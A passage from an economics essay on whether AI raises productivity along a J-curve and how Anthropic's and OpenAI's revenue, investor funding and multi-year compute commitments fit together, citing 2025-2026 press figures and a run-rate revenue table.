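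Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* gives a theory of this pattern for general-purpose technologies. In this theory, each new technology needs complementary investments. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough of them are in place, and then grows faster. For instance, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, but gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

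The J-curve is plausible, but weak results today can't confirm it, because we would also see them if AI had little to offer. It would help to know how many firms are reorganising. In October 2026 the technology chief of the consulting firm Accenture said that hardly any big firms had really rebuilt their business around AI, according to Krause. If so, most firms haven't started the expensive part of the curve, and we can learn little from their experience about what would follow it. There are some early signs of change. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of nearly 750 executives, found that demand was shifting from routine clerical work towards skilled technical roles, with little evidence of an overall fall in employment.

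### What customers pay and what investors advance

Other industries already pay AI developers a great deal, whether or not AI has made those industries more productive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from charging customers for the amount of text and other data its models processed, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

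Revenue pays for compute, which improves the models, and better models bring in more revenue. How far this loop can fund itself depends on how much of the spending customers cover. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), and customers paid for about 38 percent of it. Investors, lenders and existing cash had to cover most of the rest.

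If outside funding stays fixed, 1 percent more revenue lets OpenAI spend only 0.38 percent more. For each round of this loop between revenue and spending to be at least as large as the last, 1 percent more spending would have to raise revenue by at least 2.6 percent, which is hard to do, especially when rivals are cutting prices.

Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, cites quarterly operating losses of $13.5 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. If Anthropic's loss is for the third quarter, revenue from customers covered about 97 percent of its costs, and the 2.6 percent in the previous calculation falls to just over 1 percent.

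But Anthropic's growth has slowed sharply. The table shows its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The first two figures are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and the third is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Growth over about five months | Equivalent yearly growth |
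|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | | |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 5.2-fold | 53-fold |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | 1.7-fold | 3.7-fold |

In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The latest figures point to the lower rate. He had also warned that there wasn't enough compute to sustain the earlier pace. A company short of chips can't serve all the customers it attracts, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that demand is weakening.

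Investors are still providing far more money than customers. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in the spring, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO. The total is more than four times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, which was $33.2 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

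Much of this money will go toward future compute. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That is a little over $100 billion a year, roughly a third more than its annual revenue at the October rate. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its planned compute spending from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July.

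Fast revenue growth makes it easier to raise money from investors, so their money is partly tied to the loop. The price of compute also affects how much AI progress a given amount of revenue can buy. Todd reported in the spring that the cost of renting chips had risen 30 percent in four months, after years of falling by about 30 percent a year. By early December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rents. Lower rents would let the same revenue buy more computing, but these signs could also mean that demand was weaker than suppliers had expected.

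In the long run, revenue depends on whether AI makes customers more productive. Firms may pay for a few years without seeing gains, because the J-curve would lead them to expect a delay. But Anthropic charges mainly for use, so disappointed customers could cut their spending within months, while its compute commitments run for years.
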